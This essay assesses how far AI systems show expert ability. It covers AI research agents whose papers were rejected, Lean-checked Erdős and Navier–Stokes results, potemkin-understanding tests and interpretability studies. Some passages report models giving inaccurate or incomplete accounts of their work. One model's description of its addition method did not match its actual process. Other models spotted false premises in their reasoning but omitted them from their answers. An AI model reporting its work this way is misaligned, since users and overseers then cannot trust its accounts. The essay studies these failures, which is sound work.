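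Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since released much stronger models. They were also weak evidence at the time, because acceptance depends partly on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers without having to report the failures. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). Sakana did disclose that it had submitted three papers.

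### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. Each group gave an AI agent its central question without hinting at promising approaches, and one or two members of the group later graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for the conference. The agent couldn't have seen the answer in its training data or found it online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

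One question was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other concerned a kind of model that makes predictions from tables, and how to detect that the data it receives in use has come to differ from the data it learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking, further credit for experiments, a computer and web access. They could also ask several AI reviewers to criticise their drafts.

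People therefore chose the questions and made the final judgement, and the agents did nearly everything in between. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were incomprehensible.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on changing data got a 1.

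David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the experiments bizarre and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what was important. The papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

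Both reviewers thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours when they seemed to fail, and never went back to them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own internal reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

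Lack of time seems to explain only part of the agents' failure. They had six days while the human authors had months, and someone new to the field would probably also fail to produce a good paper in a week. But a person who knew her paper was failing would be unlikely to stop seven hours early, as one agent did, and the reviewers complained more about the choice of experiments than about the number.

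The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that AGI is not a milestone. The team reduced this concern by publishing the reviews and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness. That agent found a better set of data but otherwise failed in much the same way. It used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

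Two questions are a very small sample, and both models are now behind the best available, so a newer model might do much better. But the experiment shows that a system can be expert at carrying out research and still have poor judgement about which research to do. Someone who saw only the agents' code and experiment logs would have overestimated them as researchers.

### Ideas that look good until somebody tries them

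The opposite arrangement, in which the AI has the idea and people do the work, gives a related result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers in language technology write or review research proposals. Reviewers who didn't know the source judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human experts'. This seemed to show that AI had become better than people at coming up with research ideas.

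Si and colleagues then tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal from either an AI or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After this work, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty. This closed the AI's earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

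A proposal can be attractive because it leaves out whatever would go wrong. Experienced researchers have watched many plausible ideas fail and may avoid some bad ones without being able to say why. The models that generated these ideas are old, so the gap may be much larger or smaller now. But the study is a good reason not to credit a system with choosing a question well until someone has tried to answer it. The same applies to human proposals, though the experts' ideas held up better when people carried them out.

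### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In mathematics it is easier to know whether a result is right, but human checking is slow. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had already solved the problems but had not published their solutions. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten. Grading the 39 solutions took thirty expert referees, with two or three reading each one.

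A proof assistant can take over part of this work. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it and from a few accepted axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether the author was a professor, a student or a machine that often makes mistakes. Unlike an editor's opinion of a story, the kernel's result isn't affected by good prose.

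People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches what they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", an AI could disprove the statement in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The disproof would be correct and Lean would accept it, but it wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture.

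An AI agent attempted 353 formal statements connected with problems posed by Paul Erdős. One of the problems used the word "density". Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent disproved part of this problem on one reading of the word and proved the same part on another, while a third reading remains open. These results can all be correct without showing which reading Erdős intended.

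A check in Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found solutions that other people had already published. Finding them was useful, but Lean would have accepted those proofs just as it would new ones. Lean also doesn't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones, so people have to judge whether a result matters.

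### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of solved problems leave out important information. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also complained that companies often don't reveal how much they spent, how much people helped, or how much of the solution had already been published.

To answer most of these complaints, Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI worked with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. An AI system got one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, with no human help and no internet. A separate program checked that the AI had not altered the statement, redefined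 a term or assumed the answer.

The division of labour is unusually clear here. Bloom chose the questions and judged their importance in advance. People supplied or reviewed the formal statements. The system had to find a method and carry it out, and a program checked the result.

When Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the benchmark on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had solved two of its 68 problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, had solved none. The full run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's solutions to five and the total cost above $220,000.

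One of the extra three was a question Erdős had been asking since 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, some large enough set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. The proof doesn't establish how large the set must be. Bloom found a more natural way to think about the argument while trying to understand it.

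The 3% score was on 68 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, many of them after decades of effort. A good mathematician with three days for each would almost certainly have scored zero. The repeated attempts also provide evidence about competence as opposed to performance. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, apparently by three different arguments in each case, so those successes were not luck. It solved two others only once in three attempts. Some failures may have come from the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean rather than from a lack of mathematical ideas.

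Bloom's opinion matters because he had criticised earlier uses of his list, partly on the grounds that many of the problems AI solved first were obscure and could be solved by known methods. He and Adamczewski say this was not true of several later ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers, and they call those solutions a watershed. The similar objection from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is therefore out of date.

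Adamczewski and Bloom say that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to work out what to prove than to prove it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A week after the benchmark came out, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether, under the equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so at that point the equations would no longer describe them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, one of the versions of the problem that the official prize rules accept.

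OpenAI's account shows that people made many of the decisions. They picked the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, some aiming for a proof and some for a disproof. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, people noticed that this made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents from the other problems, and gave them the solution to work from. They also used software to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems about right.

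The agents found the method and carried it out within those limits. The successful group had about 10,000 agents at a time and reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, this would be about a century of continuous work. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write it out and check it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost between $6 million and $10 million.

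Mathematicians generally believe the proof because the Lean version compiles, but they have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Nguyen had made almost the same complaint about the rejected paper on changing data, although that paper's argument was bad and this one's is apparently sound. Perhaps such systems can't tell the important parts from the rest, or they may just write badly because nobody had rewarded them for explaining a proof to people. A human mathematician who wrote like this would have trouble getting a paper published, but few people would doubt her intelligence if the theorem was correct.

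### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. People therefore chose both the problems and what to publish, but the work in between seems to have involved much less direction than Navier–Stokes did. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

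Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this yet. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about a single prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a line of the prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. It also mentions that one of the most spectacular results, on the Riemann zeta function, was an exception to the single prompt. The zeros of this function determine much about how the prime numbers are spread out, and the Riemann hypothesis, which is still open, would confine the important ones to a single line. The manuscript claims to exclude them from a whole strip. Mathematicians could previously exclude them only from a region that kept getting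 thinner. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would certainly win a Fields Medal.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawn share, 0.4%, isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest in one day. None of the three had a proof in Lean, so their withdrawal doesn't cast doubt on the manuscripts that did.

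Press reports disagreed about whether outside experts had confirmed the results. Engadget said that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had, while International Business Times said that the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's own statement. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process and said that people still needed time to understand the work.

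Bloom's list is the best independent measure because he fixed it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. In August the count was zero. OpenAI could choose which of its results to publish, but not which problems were on Bloom's list. This makes it very hard to explain the release as a few lucky successes among easy questions. The count isn't a fair success rate, though, because OpenAI worked without the benchmark's limits on cost and time.

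By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could find and carry out proofs that few living mathematicians could have found. This is far stronger evidence than the olympiad medals and early Erdős solutions that these systems do more than repeat their training data. It is less clear how much the proofs show about research in general. Because a program can check a proof, developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward only the correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality would allow fast progress through the same kind of training, but nobody has shown that such a judge exists. Their AI reviewers rejected the agents' bad papers, but that doesn't show that the reviewers can recognize good ones.

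A system could therefore become superb at proofs while remaining mediocre at questions whose answers no program can check. Nobody has shown that this is true of the unreleased model, and comparing it with the shadow evaluations is unfair because they used weaker models. Giving the unreleased model an unpublished question of the same open-ended kind would test this.

### Why credit is hard to assign

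OpenAI's agents used an approach to Navier–Stokes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had also been getting close to a solution with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. They had already solved a version of the related problem without viscosity.

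Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned how he and Alpöge were working and adopted the same method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but that this is unlikely. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful, because a mathematician who hears that someone has solved a problem knows that it can be solved and has much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

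In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, people had chosen the question and done much of the work before Claude was involved. The published discovery would look the same whether Claude contributed the decisive idea or put together what the researchers already partly knew.

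To measure Claude's share, one would have to compare what the group knew before and afterwards. One could also give a fresh copy of the model the same question without the group's findings and see how far it got. Companies rarely report experiments like this, and they have an obvious interest in giving their AI more of the credit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI would be misleading. Crediting an AI with a discovery that people had mostly made would be equally misleading.

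When we judge a system's abilities from a result, we can count only the part that the system added, even though human scientists also use other people's work, as Newton used Kepler's.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The test is appealing because passing it would require a new way of thinking about a subject, not just an answer to a question that somebody else has made precise.

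How hard the test would be depends on what people told the system. By 1911 Einstein had already realized that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which was his central insight, and had predicted that gravity would bend light. A system trained on everything written up to that year could have read this. If the developers also asked it for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, they would have done most of the work of finding the problem. The test would be much harder if they only asked what was worth working on in physics. Checking the answer would be fairly easy in either case, because astronomers already knew of a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains and Newton's theory could not.

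The test would also be difficult to run. A single preface or footnote added after 1911 could reveal the answer if it were left in the training text. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so a system might fail because it had too little training data.

Critics usually reply that almost no human would pass. Thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge in 1911, and one produced the theory, with a friend's help on the mathematics. Chen and his co-authors therefore don't require discoveries on this scale.

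The reply is right that failure would be weak evidence against general intelligence, but it is wrong about success, which could be strong evidence for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 systems with general intelligence would pass, and only one in 100,000 systems without it. A pass would then multiply the odds of general intelligence by 100, while a failure would multiply them by about 0.999, leaving them almost unchanged. Hassabis could also say that he is asking what human minds such as Einstein's can do at their best. That standard is reasonable for a machine meant to match everything people can do, but very demanding for one meant to match a person.

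A more useful test might rely on ordinary discoveries. Researchers could end a system's training data at some date, then ask it which problems in a field deserved a year of work. They could ask the same question of doctoral students who knew only what was known at that date. If the date were recent, they would ask both now and wait. A few years later, experts could judge what came of each choice without knowing who had made it. Many doctoral students would do reasonably well at this, so a system's failure would be informative as well as its success.

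## Whether systems understand the work they produce

A translator who does an excellent job on a novel can usually explain why she chose one word over another and find and fix mistranslations in someone else's draft. If these abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people, a system's expert stories or proofs would be evidence that it can also explain, judge and correct such work.

In a practical sense, understanding means being able to use the same knowledge in several ways. Saying that a system understands its work is then a prediction about its behaviour, which researchers can test without first deciding whether anyone in Searle's room understands Chinese.

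### Writing an answer and recognising one

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) was an early attempt to show that producing work and understanding it are separate abilities in machines. It hypothesizes that models can become better at producing expert-like work than at understanding it, because developers train them to reproduce such work. People are usually better at understanding, so most of us can follow a good summary that we couldn't have written.

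"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising a news article. Each task had two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model picked the right answer from a list. On ten of the thirteen tasks, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. The models did worst when the wrong answers resembled the right one. GPT-4 always picked the correct news summary when the other options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

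The researchers also questioned models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

Both models are long out of date, and the comparison with people had weaknesses from the start. The human answers came from existing datasets, so different people wrote and picked the answers. The experiment therefore did not show that a person who writes well also picks well. The researchers assumed that people would score almost perfectly on questions about their own text. In a parallel test with pictures, Midjourney drew the images but other programs judged them, so the judging mistakes are not evidence of what Midjourney can do.

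### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the idea more precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the observation that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and her definition will reveal the mistake.

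Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, a rule that sorts every possible example into those that fit and those that don't, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for any interpretation a human might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way no human would, so it could answer those questions correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that the word it had added didn't rhyme.

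Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to apply them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and about 40% when they had to edit one. When they had to recognise examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that guessing would score 1.

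Another test checked whether models contradict themselves, and the results varied widely. Each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2% of the time (the published scores are double these rates).

The main weakness is again that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks as the models. They instead give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. It is also doubtful that stating a definition correctly shows understanding, even in humans. Many economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one in a table of payoffs. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this worry and tried a stricter test that required several correct applications as well as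 the definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

Some failures may also have little to do with whether a model understands the concept. Models process text as tokens, which don't directly show how a word sounds. Someone who learned English only from print could define rhyme perfectly and still think that "cough" rhymes with "bough".

### A similar test on models from 2026

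In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the method to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual task of applying a puzzle's rule to a new grid, they gave the model five others: write a program that carries out the rule, identify which of five examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4 solved 84% of 400 public puzzles in the usual way but passed all five additional tests on only 47%. Some of this gap is expected, because a system that sometimes makes mistakes will pass all five tests less often than any one of them. If GPT-5.4's failures on the five tests had been independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles. Its successes tended to cluster on the same puzzles, which would happen if some puzzles are harder than others.

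Beger and colleagues put more weight on contradictions between a model's program and its other answers. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time. They take this as evidence that models often fail to apply a rule they have correctly stated. But a correct program's output has to differ from a wrong answer, so a low figure is almost guaranteed. The error rate of the other answers is more informative. Adding up the published counts for all five models gives the following rates.

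| Task, for models that had written a working program | Wrong, public puzzles | Wrong, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 7% | 19% |
| Invent an example | 16% | 40% |
| Work backwards | 10% | 30% |

On the public puzzles, which the models had probably seen in training, a model that could state the rule could usually use it in other ways too. The results on 50 new puzzles look much worse, but a program only had to handle the few examples the model had seen and one test grid to count as working. Just over half of the working programs for the new puzzles also passed a check on many more grids, compared with more than nine in ten for the public puzzles. So in many of the new cases, the model had probably found a slightly wrong rule rather than contradicted itself.

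A further experiment suggests that many of the failures are ordinary unreliability. It used twenty puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given the same kind of test five times. Without the task of inventing examples, where repeated results were especially erratic, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. If models typically had knowledge they could use in one way but not another, varying the test should have made a bigger difference.

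Two other results are more worrying for someone who wants to infer ability from finished work. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles in the usual way, 63% against 88% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two passed all five tests about equally often. The answers alone were a poor guide to which model could do more with the rules. Models were also bad at spotting plausible human mistakes, which an editor or referee has to catch. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong human answers as correct.

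Nobody gave these tests to a proper sample of people, and some puzzles may allow more than one reasonable rule. The models also had small thinking budgets. Larger ones might have raised their scores, since Claude's score for passing all five tests fell from 38% to 22% when it had no thinking budget.

### Noticing a fault and mentioning it

Judging an argument is closer to research than judging coloured grids. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated, among other things, whether each critique attacks something central and whether it succeeds. Of the few models tested, the generally more capable ones did better, but letting them reason for longer didn't typically help. The link with general capability fits the prediction that judgement improves along with other abilities,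 although it doesn't show that any model judges as well as the experts.

A system may also identify a fault without mentioning it in its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests how models respond to requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise, as when someone asks which direct train to take to an island with no railway. In about 27% of the cases where a model's written reasoning identified the false premise, its final answer didn't point it out. Someone who read only the answers would have underestimated how often the models identified false premises.

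The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a related weakness. AI reviewers gave them sound criticism, but the agents were poor at acting on it. So the abilities to judge work and to correct it need separate tests.

### Matching people for different reasons

A system may reach the same verdicts as people but use different criteria. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, published in PNAS in 2025, Edoardo Loru, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues had six language models rate the reliability of news sites, and compared the results with professional ratings and with the judgements of non-experts. The non-experts followed the same procedure as the models: they chose criteria, looked up content and justified a verdict. The models' verdicts often matched the professional ratings, but their criteria differed from the non-experts'. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may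 rely on associations between certain words and reliability, and so mistake a trustworthy style for trustworthy content.

A model that rates articles by their style will do well as long as serious newspapers sound serious, but it will fail on a fraudulent site that imitates them. The criteria a model gives may not be the ones that produced its rating, so a more convincing test would be to rewrite a false article in the style of a good newspaper and see whether the rating rises.

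In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) try to show directly that systems without human-like mechanisms can produce human-like results. They criticise Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers fine-tuned on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. The developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

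Da Pelo and colleagues focus on one experiment, which Centaur's developers had used as important evidence. The player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Centaur predicts what a human player will choose. On average (using the geometric mean), it gave a probability of about 60% to the choice the person actually made, where guessing would give 50%. Da Pelo and colleagues got 56% to 58% from five ordinary language models without Centaur's fine-tuning.

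However, the ordinary models' instructions came with a file that listed where each rocket would fly on each trial and which aliens would give treasure. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current trial's rewards from two of these models, their scores fell to about 51% and 50%. This shows that a good score can come from something quite unlike a human decision, but not that Centaur got its score that way, because Centaur worked from the history of the session.

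The comparison with brain scans has a similar problem. The models had to produce a pattern of activity across fourteen brain regions for each decision, and the best model's patterns had an average correlation of 0.93 with real ones. But that model's instructions included an example of such a pattern. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been partly copying the example, and rightly conclude that a high correlation is weak evidence of a brain-like process.

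Their general warning applies better to some kinds of work than to others. When a person has only two options, many different processes can lead to the same choice. Far fewer would produce a long, correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, for much the same reason that no machine could store a reply to every conversation. The systems they used as stand-ins also have broad abilities, so the experiment doesn't show that a system with no other abilities can produce expert work.

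### Looking inside the model

Behaviour usually has several possible explanations, so some researchers study what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. Researchers look for patterns of activation that appear when a particular idea, such as rabbits, is relevant.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so finding such a pattern doesn't show that the network relies on it. You may be able to tell from a thermometer on the kitchen wall that the oven is on, but cooling the thermometer won't cool the oven. To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers change it while the model is running. If they have interpreted it correctly, the output should change in the way they predict, and unrelated changes of the same size should not have that effect.

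In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board. They found patterns in its activations that recorded which squares held which player's pieces. When they altered these patterns, as though a piece had changed colour, the network switched to predicting moves that would be legal on the altered board. This showed that the network had been using something like a board to choose its predictions.

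Researchers at Anthropic used a similar method on poetry in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although the model writes one token at a time, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The earlier words would probably not have fitted "green" if the researchers had only forced a different last word.

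This is good evidence against the idea that predicting the next token prevents a model from planning. But it concerns one line of verse, and planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning a novel. The researchers also said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples show that the model can plan but not how often it does.

The same study found that Claude's description of how it added two numbers didn't match the method it had used. To add 36 and 59, it used one process to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

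Later in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in roughly a fifth of trials. So a model's reports about itself sometimes reflect what is happening inside it, but they are too unreliable to accept without checking.

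### People who can't explain what they do

People, like machines, can give false accounts of their own methods. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Native English speakers also use "a" and "the" almost perfectly, though most would struggle to explain the rules.

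So a bad explanation is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, and a failure to recognise mistakes is stronger evidence. The native speaker who can't explain the rules for "the" will still notice at once when someone leaves it out, and can put it back. GPT-4's trouble with subtly wrong summaries and the newer models' trouble with mistaken puzzle answers are therefore more damaging to the prediction than Claude's story about carrying the one.

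The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes in comparing models with people. One is to assume that a model which fails a test must lack the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. For example, a model may fail to find rhymes because it works on tokens. The other is to assume that a model which succeeds by an unfamiliar method can't really have the ability.

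The scoring system of Da Pelo and colleagues shows how easy it is to make the second mistake. Centaur loses points because, unlike a person, it isn't limited to holding three or four items in working memory. That is fair if Centaur is meant to explain how people think, as its developers hoped, but it would be a strange reason to mark down a system that is only meant to think as well as people do.

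A system's unfamiliar method still matters when it makes the system fail in ways people don't expect. Claude's way of adding is odd, but if it gives the right sum for numbers of any reasonable size, Claude can add. A model that rates news sites by their vocabulary will agree with the experts until a site publishes nonsense in the vocabulary of reliable sites, so it can't yet judge a site's reliability.

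## Whether expert work in some fields predicts ability in others

An AI that can explain and correct its work in one field may still be useless in another. We expect people who are skilled in one field to have ability in others, but researchers seem to disagree about whether this holds for AI. Studies of benchmark scores find that models that beat others on one test usually beat them on the rest. Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI. Both can be right, because the studies compare models with one another and Mitchell compares them with people.

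### Why people's test scores correlate

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked quite different. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means one score exactly predicts the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different mental tests.

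A correlation of 0.5 supports only a modest prediction. Suppose a woman scores two standard deviations above average on a vocabulary test, ahead of about 98% of people. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are.) If a spatial test correlates with the vocabulary test at 0.5, our best guess is that she will score one standard deviation above average on it, ahead of about 84%. If scores follow a bell curve, she has a 12% chance of doing at least as well as she did on vocabulary, and the same chance of falling below average. So even in people, excellence at one thing predicts general competence much better than it predicts excellence at something else.

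Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind all the correlations. With every score measured in standard deviations from the average, the simplest version of his model is

score on a test = λ × g + whatever is specific to that test.

The number λ, called the loading, measures how strongly the test depends on g. If two tests have loadings of 0.7 and share nothing except g, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and g accounts for 49% of the variance in scores on each. In factor analysis, researchers start with the correlations they observe and look for the loadings that would best reproduce them. In human samples, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

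The method doesn't reveal what g is, because at least three explanations of g predict that test scores will correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern, which nobody disputes, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Spearman thought of g as a sort of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities and that any two tests have some of them in common. A more recent theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood. For example, reading may help a child with arithmetic word problems.

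### The same pattern in models

Ilić and Gignac analysed language models' test scores as if the models were people. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used twelve tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are well above those for humans.

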